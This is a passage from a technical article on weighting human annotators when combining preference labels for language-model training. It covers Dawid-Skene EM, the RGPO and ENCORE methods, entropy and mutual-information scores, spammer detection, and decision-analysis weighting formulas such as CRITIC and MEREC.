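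In the M-step, this pair counts as 0.11 of a pair where A is better and 0.89 of a pair where B is better. Dan voted for A, so he gets 0.11 of a correct label and 0.89 of an error. Adding up these fractions over all of Dan's pairs gives his new table. If the fractions for "A is better" add up to 20 over all his pairs, and to 15 over the pairs where he voted for A, his new entry for "labels A when A is better" is 15/20 = 0.75. The new π is the average of the probabilities over all pairs. Neither step can lower the likelihood, and the developer repeats both until the estimates stop changing.

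If every annotator makes errors equally often in both directions and A and B are equally common, the E-step is exactly the log-odds weighted vote. A full error table also lets a person's vote for A carry a different weight from their vote for B. Fay's vote for B multiplies the odds of B by 8, but her vote for A multiplies the odds of A by only 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, because she wrongly picks A more often than she wrongly picks B. Someone who picks A 90% of the time whatever the truth has two identical rows in their error table, so their vote has no effect. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid-Skene model recovered 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points more correct labels than a vote with one weight per annotator.

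### The model on real labels

Estimates from a fitted model can differ considerably from those based on a majority vote. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, used data from three radiologists who checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The majority vote found thickening in 4.5% of the men. If that vote is taken as the truth, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The fitted model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases.

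Under the fitted error rates, a man had a 27% chance of having the condition if only the first radiologist flagged him, and a 6% chance if only the second did. A majority vote classes him as healthy in both cases. The second radiologist's vote counts for less because he raised false alarms on 3.5% of healthy men, about three times as often as the others. Walter and Irwig caution that he may have been less accurate or used different criteria, and that the other two may have made the same mistakes. The labels alone couldn't show which of these explanations was right.

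Combined labels can have high probabilities even when annotators often disagree. Passonneau and Carpenter asked online workers which sense of a word was used in a sentence, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. Agreement between trained annotators, measured by alpha, was below 0.50 for 20 of the 45 words. Yet for 42 of the 45, the model gave 80% of the labels inferred from the workers' answers a probability above 0.99. The model assumes that workers make errors independently, so if 25 people misread a definition in the same way, it would give the wrong label an equally high probability.

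### What the labels can settle

The model needs enough annotators to label the same items. With two possible labels, each annotator has two unknown error rates, and the share of pairs where A is better is one more unknown. That makes 5 unknowns for two annotators, 7 for three and 9 for four. The data provide the frequency of each combination of labels, which gives 3, 7 and 15 independent numbers. Two annotators are therefore too few, as Walter and Irwig explain. Three are just enough if they all judge the same items, but that leaves no information to test whether their errors are independent.

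A simpler version of the model gives each annotator a single accuracy and treats A and B as equally common. The kappa formula then shows how three annotators are enough. Multiplying Ana's kappa with Ben by her kappa with Cleo and dividing by Ben's kappa with Cleo cancels the other two people's factors:

(2p_Ana − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64

So 2p_Ana − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and Ana's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, the other kappas require Ben's to be 0.2 and Cleo's to be 0.4.

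No amount of data can decide between these two solutions. Suppose Ana and Ben vote for A and Cleo votes for B. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of these votes is

½ × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.15.

The first term covers the case where A is better, and the second covers the case where B is better. With accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the same two terms appear in the opposite order, so the total is again 0.15. The same holds for every combination of votes. Swapping every true label and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, provided that the shares of A and B are swapped too. This means that a solution in which the annotators are mostly right fits the votes exactly as well as one in which they are mostly wrong.

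Developers choose between the two by assuming that most annotators are better than chance. They usually build this assumption into EM's starting values, because EM finds a peak of the likelihood near where it starts, which may not be the highest. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority vote as the natural and common starting point. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) instead starts from error tables in which everyone is almost always right. This fitted held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts and kept the labels from swapping. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proves that one round of EM is enough to reach the best possible error rate if the starting values come from a suitable statistical estimate.

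Gold items are a firmer basis for the choice. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to labels from two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting tables. Outside information of this kind is essential when there are only two annotators.

If most annotators share a mistake, the assumption fails and the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the regular annotators were all wrong on the same 30 specialist pairs. With enough regular annotators, the model would estimate their error rate at zero and the specialist's at 30%.

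### RGPO: applying the model to preference training

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene model to train language models, in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO uses annotator reliability to choose the consensus label for each pair and to decide how much the pair counts in training.

RGPO uses three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each annotator therefore has a three-by-three table. After running EM, the developer gives each pair its most probable label, then drops the pairs labeled as ties because DPO needs a winner and a loser.

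Each annotator's reliability score q is the average of the three diagonal entries of the table, which are the probabilities of giving the right label when A is better, when B is better and when the true answer is a tie. Someone who is right on 80% of the A pairs, 80% of the B pairs and 30% of the ties scores (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 = 0.63. Someone who always gives the same label scores 1/3, as does someone who picks one of the three at random. Neither provides any information, but both get a third of a perfect annotator's weight in the next step, whereas using the full tables, as in the E-step, would have given their labels no influence.

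Huang and colleagues say the score doesn't unfairly penalize people who judged many ambiguous pairs, but the model has no term for difficulty. It can treat an ambiguous pair as a tie, but if a pair has a real winner that is hard to spot, a mistake on it counts against the annotator as much as a mistake on an easy pair. Other researchers have added item difficulty to the Dawid-Skene model. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether the labels determine a unique solution for these larger models.

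The weight of each pair depends on how divided the annotators were. RGPO sets aside the tie votes and adds up the reliability scores on each side to get the shares P_A and P_B. It then computes the entropy H of those shares and the consistency s:

s = 1 − H

Consistency is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A final formula turns it into the weight that multiplies the pair's loss:

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

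Here tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0, and λ is a scaling coefficient (unrelated to the λ in EffiARA). At the default λ = 1, a pair with an evenly split vote gets a weight of ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, and a pair with a unanimous vote gets ½ × (0.76 + 1) = 0.88. The evenly split pair therefore still counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one.

Differences in reliability change these weights only a little. Suppose four annotators have scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and three prefer A while one prefers B. If the dissenter has the score of 0.5, then P_B = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, H = 0.72, s = 0.28 and the weight is 0.64. If the dissenter has a score of 0.7, the weight is 0.57. Without reliability scores, a 3-1 vote gets 0.59. Because tie votes don't count, two votes for A and two ties get the full weight of 0.88, provided the model still chose A as the label.

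### What RGPO achieved

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO using only the helpfulness judgments from two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 pairs and 227 annotators) and part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. The baselines combined the labels with equal weights and also dropped ties.

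The evaluation used two benchmarks in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judging model's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard's 500 requests are more difficult. The table gives the results for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, including versions that leave out one half of the method.

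| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| DPO with RGPO | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| RGPO labels, no pair weights | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Pair weights, no estimated reliability | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.5% |

The estimated labels account for about 70% of the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 60% on Arena-Hard. Weighting pairs without estimating reliability did about as well as plain DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and worse on the other two measures.

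RGPO improved 32 of 36 results across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The four declines were small and all occurred with Qwen. On MultiPref, Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. On HelpSteer2, the raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 40.31% to 39.83% with DPO and from 40.60% to 40.04% with IPO.

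The largest gains were with SimPO, though some of these came from a training run that had gone badly wrong. On HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%, still below the score before training. On MultiPref, SimPO had worked well for Qwen, and RGPO raised its length-controlled win rate further, from 73.09% to 80.05%.

### Where the gain may come from

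RGPO also leaves less data to train on because it labels more pairs as ties, which are no use for training. The share of ties rose from 12% with equal weights to 29% with RGPO on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs, 19% fewer than the baseline's 9,177, and training time per epoch also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues present this as greater efficiency, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it.

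The improvement in quality might then come from dropping contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust. Huang and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by removing the labels that annotators had marked as unconfident or as guesses. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's, and the length-controlled win rate to 36.08%. But it removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would drop the 19% of pairs with the closest votes and use ordinary majority labels for the rest.

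The HelpSteer2 results also point towards this explanation. That dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the file instead, treating all the first labels as one annotator's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. The reliability scores ran from 0.48 to 0.70. The researchers argue that the positions capture real differences in labelling behaviour, because some had higher average scores and others had larger gaps between the two responses. These differences could also come from how the file orders its labels, or from extra annotators judging only certain pairs. Yet the length-controlled gain for Llama with DPO was 3.0 points on HelpSteer2, slightly more than the 2.8 points on MultiPref, where the identities were real. Shuffling the identities in MultiPref would show how much they matter, but Huang and colleagues report no such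 test.

For MultiPref, the scores averaged 0.65 and mostly lay between 0.5 and 0.8, with a tail below 0.4. Huang and colleagues traced the tail mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. This is likely because, if only one of a person's pairs is a true tie, their label on that pair decides a third of their score. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary labels to each row of the table before computing the entries. The GitHub study added the equivalent of 2 correct labels and 0.5 of each kind of error. With three possible labels, someone who got their only tie wrong would then have an entry of 2/4 = 0.5 for ties, instead of 0.

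The choice of pair weights had an uneven effect. Using the consistency s directly as the weight, so that an evenly split pair counts for nothing, gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.54%, the same as plain DPO. Changing λ made a difference of up to three points, with no clear trend:

| λ | Weight of a unanimous pair (even split = 0.5) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
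| 0.5 | 0.98 | 36.07% | 44.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 37.65% | 44.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 36.88% | 46.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.69 | 36.40% | 45.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.66 | 39.08% | 45.2% |

The flattest weights, with λ = 3, gave the highest length-controlled win rate. Differences between neighbouring settings were often as large as the gain over plain DPO, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. All six settings beat plain DPO on both measures, though by less than one point at λ = 0.5.

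## Weights from entropy

The entropy of the votes on one pair can set the weight of that pair, as in RGPO, but not the weight of a person. To weight people, a developer needs the entropy of each annotator's own answers. Someone who picks the first response on 80 pairs out of 100 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, the same as a 4-1 vote, but here the number reflects one person's habit and not disagreement between people. (The entropy weight method from decision analysis uses a different distribution again, that of one annotator's scores across responses.)

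The case for giving less weight to annotators with high entropy is a short argument:

1. Careless annotators answer at random.
2. Random answers fall evenly on the options.
3. Careful annotators' answers do not fall evenly on the options.
4. Therefore an annotator with high entropy is probably careless.

All three premises are doubtful for preference labels.

### How careless annotators answer

Some careless annotators answer at random, but others follow a pattern. *On Spammer Detection in Crowdsourcing Pairwise Comparison Tasks* (Ak, Abid and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of unreliable annotator in experiments where people choose between two images. A random voter picks an image at random. A repeater always picks the same side. An inverted voter picks the image they like less, perhaps because they misread the question. An entropy penalty would give the repeater, whose entropy is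 zero, more weight than anyone else. It would give an inverted voter the same weight as an honest one, because reversing every answer leaves the entropy unchanged.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns in real data. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered still included the labels of known spammers, people whom the original researchers had excluded for poor work. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 were spammers. In a survey of online workers, 207 people answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. Most spammers had about the same entropy as everyone else. A minority, most clearly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave the same answer nearly every time.

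This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but neither dataset contains choices between two responses. The original researchers also identified spammers partly from their labelling patterns, so they may have been more likely to catch people who kept repeating one answer.

Fleisig and colleagues also added artificial spammers to both datasets and tried to detect them with three methods, including average kappa with the other annotators. All three worked well on spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa failed on both datasets, because that answer often matches other people's. Preference data are less vulnerable to this if the order of the responses is random, since always picking the first response then produces only chance agreement.

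Careless behaviour can also change during a project. Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 tests in which online workers compared synthetic voices. At least one type of cheating became more common over time when nobody checked for it.

### Why an even spread is not a warning sign

An annotator can answer at random without choosing each response equally often. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answer doesn't depend on the right answer, like a person flipping a coin that may be biased. Someone who picks the first response 90% of the time without reading either one is a spammer by this definition, but their answers have an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

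Careful annotators usually have evenly spread answers. If a developer shows each pair in random order, the better response comes first half the time. A perfect annotator therefore picks the first response half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum and the same as for someone who guesses at random. An annotator who is right 90% of the time, whether the better response comes first or second, also has an entropy of 1 bit.

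When the order of responses is random, the developer should worry about low entropy rather than high entropy. Over 100 pairs, an annotator who ignores position will pick the first response between 40 and 60 times about 96% of the time, which gives an entropy of at least 0.97 bits. The annotator who picked it 80 times, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, almost certainly favours the first position. A penalty on high entropy would give this annotator more weight than one who ignores position.

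If the responses in each pair aren't shown in random order, an annotator's entropy depends on how the developer arranged them. If the better response comes first in 95% of pairs, a perfect annotator has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while someone who guesses at random still has 1 bit. Penalizing entropy would then give the perfect annotator more weight than the guesser, but only because of the arrangement, and it would give the most weight to someone who always picked the first response.

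### Mutual information with the right answer

The entropy of an annotator's answers says nothing about whether those answers depend on which response is better. Mutual information does measure this. It is the entropy of the answers minus the average entropy that remains once the right answer is known:

I = H(answers) − H(answers, given the right answer)

Waterhouse (2013) proposed it in *Pay by the Bit* as a way to score and pay people who answer questions with one correct answer. When the better response comes first half the time and the annotator is right with probability p in either position, the first term is 1 bit and the second is H(p), the entropy of a split between p and 1 − p. The score is therefore 1 − H(p). For an accuracy of 0.9, H(p) is 0.47 and the score is 0.53 bits.

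| Annotator | Accuracy | Entropy of answers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| Wrong 90% of the time | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Picks at random | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always picks the first | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Right if the first is better, otherwise guesses | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

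Mutual information is zero for both the guesser and the person who always picks the first response. It is the same for someone who is right 90% of the time and someone who is wrong 90% of the time, because a developer who knows about the errors can reverse the second person's labels. The last row adapts Waterhouse's example. An annotator who is right 75% of the time in both positions would score only 0.19 bits. The annotator in that row has the same accuracy but scores 0.31 bits, because the second response is always better when they pick it.

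Mutual information works well for ranking annotators but poorly as a voting weight. It is never negative, so an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time would get a positive weight, and their mistaken votes would support the wrong answer unless the developer reversed them first. It also exaggerates differences in accuracy. Six annotators of accuracy 0.6 can outvote one of accuracy 0.9 with log-odds weights, but it would take 19 with mutual information as the weight.

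### The need for a right answer

Mutual information is harder to calculate than plain entropy because it requires gold items or an estimate of the right answers. Waterhouse calculates it from the error tables and category shares that a Dawid-Skene model produces, so no individual answer has to be known. She applied it to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five people rated 45 patients' fitness for anesthesia in four categories. The uncertainty about a patient's true category was 1.67 bits, and one rating removed between 0.94 and 1.15 bits of it, depending on the rater. After one rating from the best rater, a second from the same person would have removed another 0.27 bits, compared with 0.33 for a rating from a particular colleague. A developer collecting two labels per pair can use the same calculation to choose which two annotators to ask.

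The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated answers. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the regular annotators all made the same mistakes on 30 specialist pairs, and the model took their answers as correct. It would therefore credit each of them with 1 bit and the specialist with 0.12 bits, when the true figures are the reverse. Waterhouse warns that annotators who agree on their answers in advance can distort the results of any method of this kind, even one that includes some gold items.

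Chance also inflates the estimate in small samples, because mutual information can't fall below zero. For example, a developer might test an annotator who guesses at random on ten gold items and put the observed accuracy into 1 − H(p). The score is zero only if the annotator gets exactly five right, which happens 25% of the time. The average score is 0.08 bits, more than twice the true score of an annotator with accuracy 0.6.

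### Related scores for ranking people

Raykar and Yu's score for annotators is based on the same idea as mutual information. Let α be the probability that an annotator picks the first response when it is better, and β the probability that they pick the second when that one is better. The score is

S = (α + β − 1)².

An annotator whose choice doesn't depend on the right answer has α = 1 − β and so scores zero, however strongly they favor one position. An annotator with the same accuracy p in both positions scores (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.04 at 0.6 and 0.64 again at 0.1.

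Raykar and Yu tested the score on several datasets, estimating α and β with EM. In one, 39 people said which of two species of bird appeared in each of 108 pictures. One person came last by accuracy but near the middle by this score, because they had apparently swapped the two species. Raykar and Yu recalculated each score on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked people by the lower end of the resulting range, so someone with a high score from only a few labels ranked low.

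A low score doesn't prove that an annotator was careless. In a dataset of news articles, one low-ranked annotator had debated what the question meant and changed strategy at least once, according to the people who ran the project.

Ipeirotis (2011) described a score based on the spread of a different distribution, the probability of each possible right answer given an annotator's label. The developer calculates these probabilities from the annotator's known error rates. With four categories, a label from someone who guesses leaves each category at 25%, and the expected cost of error is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. A label from a good annotator might leave one category at 99% and another at 1%, which gives an expected cost of 0.0198. The quality score is one minus the ratio of the annotator's expected cost to the guesser's, or about 0.97 here. When two answers are equally common and the annotator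 is equally accurate in both positions, the score is (2p − 1)², the same as Raykar and Yu's.

These scores can also be used to decide which annotators to remove. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, repeatedly removed the annotators who looked like spammers and estimated the labels again from the rest. Their method was at least as accurate as earlier ones and used far fewer annotators. Removal is riskier where opinions legitimately differ. Fleisig and colleagues tested methods that look only at labelling patterns and found that they worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. Beyond that, every method moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

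### ENCORE: an entropy penalty on scoring rules

The best-known result in favour of an entropy penalty concerns scoring rules rather than people. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to combine ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of toxic language, into one reward. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 1 on each rule. The responses came from about 70,000 pairs in two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had already marked the safer or better response.

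For each rule, the researchers computed the entropy of its scores over all responses. They also computed its accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the response that people preferred had the higher score. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / (sum of e^(−H_j/τ) over all rules j),

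where H_k is the rule's entropy and τ, set to 2, controls the strength of the penalty. Three rules with entropies of 1, 2 and 3 would get weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A very large τ makes the weights equal, and a very small one gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy. The reward is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), a longer version of the paper, found the correlation again in further tests. It was −0.94 when a smaller model scored 170,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and −0.89 with 20 rules. But each correlation is calculated from only 10 or 20 points, one per rule, and the tests share many rules and responses. The cause may also be specific to these rules. The longer paper singles out the rule on violence as having especially high entropy. That rule scores responses on whether they condemn violence, which is hard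 to judge when the conversation has nothing to do with violence. Its scores might then vary a lot without indicating much about which response is better.

### The theoretical argument

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight anyway. Suppose a developer learns the weights by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight of rule k is

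sum over pairs of D × (rule k's score for A − rule k's score for B),

where D, the slope of the loss on that pair, always lies between −1 and 1. If the rule's scores are unrelated to which response is better, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel over many pairs. The slope stays near zero, and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

This shows that training ignores uninformative rules, but it doesn't show that high-entropy rules are uninformative. The proof assumes that a rule with evenly spread scores picks between responses at random. But a rule could give the better response 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 equally often, and the worse one 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 equally often. Its scores would be spread evenly over ten values, yet it would pick the better response every time. The published version adds a remark that entropy is a smooth proxy for how informative a rule is, but doesn't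 prove it.

By contrast, a rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't tell any two responses apart. Li and colleagues reply that a capable model would rarely score this way, and that if it did, the responses might all satisfy the rule.

### What ENCORE achieved

The researchers trained a model based on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the ten scores. They then compared ways of weighting the scores on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The table shows the average score over five tests and the scores on the two tests where the methods differed most. On the other three, every method in the table scored at least 97%.

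| How the rules are combined | Average | Requests to refuse (Do Not Answer) | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |
| Five rules with the lowest entropy | 87.3% | 90.4% | 68.8% |
| Five random rules | 84.3% | 87.5% | 62.0% |

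ENCORE's three-point gain over equal weights comes mostly from the Do Not Answer test. Five random rules also beat equal weights by eight points on that test, so some of ENCORE's gain there may come from reducing the influence of a few unhelpful rules, which many other weightings would also do.

With a second base model, ENCORE averaged 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random weights. However, its five test scores in that experiment are identical to the first experiment's scores for the five rules with the lowest entropy, whose average was reported as 87.3%. The same five scores can't have both averages, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

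The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of weighting each rule by its measured accuracy. The researchers could have done this because people had already marked the preferred response in every pair. Entropy would be most useful where no such labels exist, but without them a developer couldn't check that the correlation still held.

### Applying the result to people

ENCORE's result could carry over to annotators only if they scored individual responses. If they only choose between two responses shown in random order, careful annotators and guessers both have an entropy of 1 bit, so an entropy penalty would weight them equally.

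Annotators would also have to score the same responses, or very similar ones. In ENCORE, one model scored the same responses on every rule. In a preference project, someone who sees responses ranging from terrible to excellent should give a wider range of scores than someone who sees only good ones. People also use scales differently. On a 100-point scale, the scores of someone who distinguishes 62 from 67 will have higher entropy than those of someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100, even if both rank the responses in the same order.

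Finally, entropy weighting would require careless annotators' scores to be more evenly spread than careful annotators' scores, and Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse among the spammers who stood out. Constant scores also do more harm when they come from a person than from a rule. A rule that gives both responses the same score doesn't affect which one wins, however large its weight. But an annotator who always picks the first response adds a full vote to every pair, and half of those votes are wrong.

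A developer could test this by giving a few dozen annotators the same gold items and comparing their entropy with their accuracy. If annotators with higher entropy were more accurate, the penalty would favour the less accurate ones.

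## Objective weighting methods from decision analysis

Decision analysts have formulas for computing how much each consideration should count when they choose between options that differ in many ways. Some of these formulas use entropy, though not in the same way as ENCORE. A few researchers have adapted the formulas to weight people.

### From criteria to annotators

Objective weighting methods start with a table that has one row for each option and one column for each criterion. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering*, give an example with four energy sources for India (solar, wind, hydro and biomass) and ten criteria, including cost, greenhouse gas emissions and social acceptance. The analyst puts the columns on a common scale and gives each criterion a weight. The simplest way to rank the options is to add up each one's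 weighted scores.

An objective weighting method computes the criteria weights from the table alone. With a subjective method, the analyst instead asks decision-makers how much each criterion matters. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) applied five objective methods to one assessment to reduce bias.

Weights are called "objective" when nobody has stated which criteria matter more, but that doesn't make them correct. In the energy table, emissions range from 11 to 230 grams per kilowatt-hour, while social acceptance ranges from 3.56 to 4.58 on a five-point scale. The entropy weight method, applied to these raw figures, gives emissions more than 100 times the weight of social acceptance, although nobody has said emissions matter that much more. Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria*, calls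 it a mistake to think that weights are objective because their calculation is purely technical. An analyst still has to choose the formula, and different formulas give different weights.

To apply these methods to preference data, a developer can put responses in the rows and annotators in the columns. Each cell holds one annotator's score for one response, and each column's weight is that annotator's weight. The arithmetic is unchanged, but annotators usually answer the same question about a response, whereas criteria such as cost and emissions measure different properties of an energy source.

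### The entropy weight method

Let x_ij be annotator j's score for response i, with m responses in total. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each score by the annotator's total, which gives the shares p_ij = x_ij / (sum of annotator j's scores).
2. Compute the entropy of those shares, e_j = −(sum over responses of p_ij ln p_ij) / ln m. Dividing by ln m makes the maximum 1.
3. Subtract it from 1, which gives d_j = 1 − e_j.
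4. Divide by the total over all annotators, so that the weights add up to 1: w_j = d_j / (sum of all the d's).

Suppose that Gus, Hana and Ivo score the same four responses from 1 to 10.

| Annotator | Scores | Shares | Entropy e | 1 − e | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 7, 6, 5, 6 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.21, 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Hana | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.573 | 0.427 | 99% |
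| Ivo | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Ivo's zero weight is harmless, since identical scores can't affect the ranking whatever their weight. The problem is that Hana gets 85 times the weight of Gus because her scores contrast more. She may have found one excellent response and three terrible ones, or she may have clicked the ends of the scale to finish quickly. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses no information about which response is better.

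Some decision analysts have used the entropy method to weight people instead of criteria. Azadfallah (2018), in *A New Entropy-Based Approach to Determine the Weights of Decision Makers*, gives each expert a separate weight for each criterion, with lower entropy earning more weight. Gürbüz and Çiçekli (2024), in *Entropy-based Constant and Variable Weight Determination for Decision Makers*, argue that one earlier adaptation is wrong because its weights don't follow the method's basic idea. Aydoğdu (2026), in *A Spherical fuzzy entropy–driven TOPSIS framework with hybrid weighting for group decision-making*, also derives expert weights from entropy, but uses entropy to measure how vague an expert's judgments are. A completely definite judgment has zero entropy, whatever scores the expert gives to the other options.

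### Does more variation mean more weight or less?

Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah write that entropy weighting gives higher weights to criteria that vary more across the options. But Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, write that it gives more variable attributes lower weights.

The formula shows that the first description is correct. If all the scores are equal, the shares are equal, entropy is at its maximum and the weight is zero. As the scores move apart, entropy falls and the weight rises. The confusion probably comes from the everyday sense of entropy as disorder, which suggests that varied scores should have high entropy.

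Akay and colleagues also propose their own formula for weighing ethical considerations in simulated military decisions. For each attribute, they measure how much its value varies across situations under each course of action. They say that an attribute should count for less if this variance is similar for every course of action. But their first formula makes the weight proportional to the entropy of the variances, which is highest when the variances are equal, so it gives such attributes the most weight.

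ENCORE and the entropy weight method both give more weight to annotators with lower entropy, but they measure entropy differently. ENCORE would give Ivo the largest weight because he gives every response the same score. The entropy weight method gives him no weight because it measures how evenly an annotator's total is divided among the responses, and his is divided equally.

### CRITIC

CRITIC, short for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", dates from 1995. It gives more weight to a column whose values vary widely and to one that differs from the other columns. *Benchmark Health Index*, a 2026 study of tests for language models, sets out the steps, which for annotators are:

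1. Rescale each annotator's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is max-min normalization.
2. Compute the standard deviation σ_j of each annotator's rescaled scores.
3. Compute the correlation r_jk between every two annotators, which runs from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (in full agreement).
4. Multiply the standard deviation by the summed lack of correlation: C_j = σ_j × (sum over annotators k of (1 − r_jk)).
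5. Divide by the total, so that w_j = C_j / (sum of all the C's).

Suppose Jo and Kim both score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, while Leo scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three have the same standard deviation σ. Jo's correlation is 1 with Kim and −1 with Leo, so her total is σ × (0 + 2) = 2σ, and Kim's is the same. Leo's correlation is −1 with both, so his total is σ × (2 + 2) = 4σ. The weights are 25% for Jo, 25% for Kim and 50% for Leo.

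With these weights, all four responses tie with a combined score of 2.5, because Leo's weighted scores exactly cancel Jo and Kim's. With equal weights, the combined ranking would have followed Jo and Kim's order.

Mukhametzyanov argues that negative correlation shouldn't raise a weight and that the formula should use the absolute value of r. This makes sense for criteria, since a column that exactly reverses another contains the same information. In the example, however, every correlation would then count as 1, so every C would be zero and the weights would be undefined.

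### MEREC

MEREC, the "method based on the removal effects of criteria", is newer, dating from 2021. It asks how much the overall scores would change if one column were removed. With n annotators and only positive scores, the steps are:

1. Divide each annotator's lowest score by each of their scores: n_ij = (annotator j's lowest score) / x_ij. The lowest-scored response gets 1, and better ones get less.
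2. Compute an overall value for each response, S_i = ln(1 + (1/n) × sum over annotators of |ln n_ij|).
3. Compute the same value with annotator j left out of the sum but still dividing by n. Call it S_i(−j).
4. Add up the changes over all responses: E_j = sum over responses of |S_i(−j) − S_i|.
5. Divide by the total, so that w_j = E_j / (sum of all the E's).

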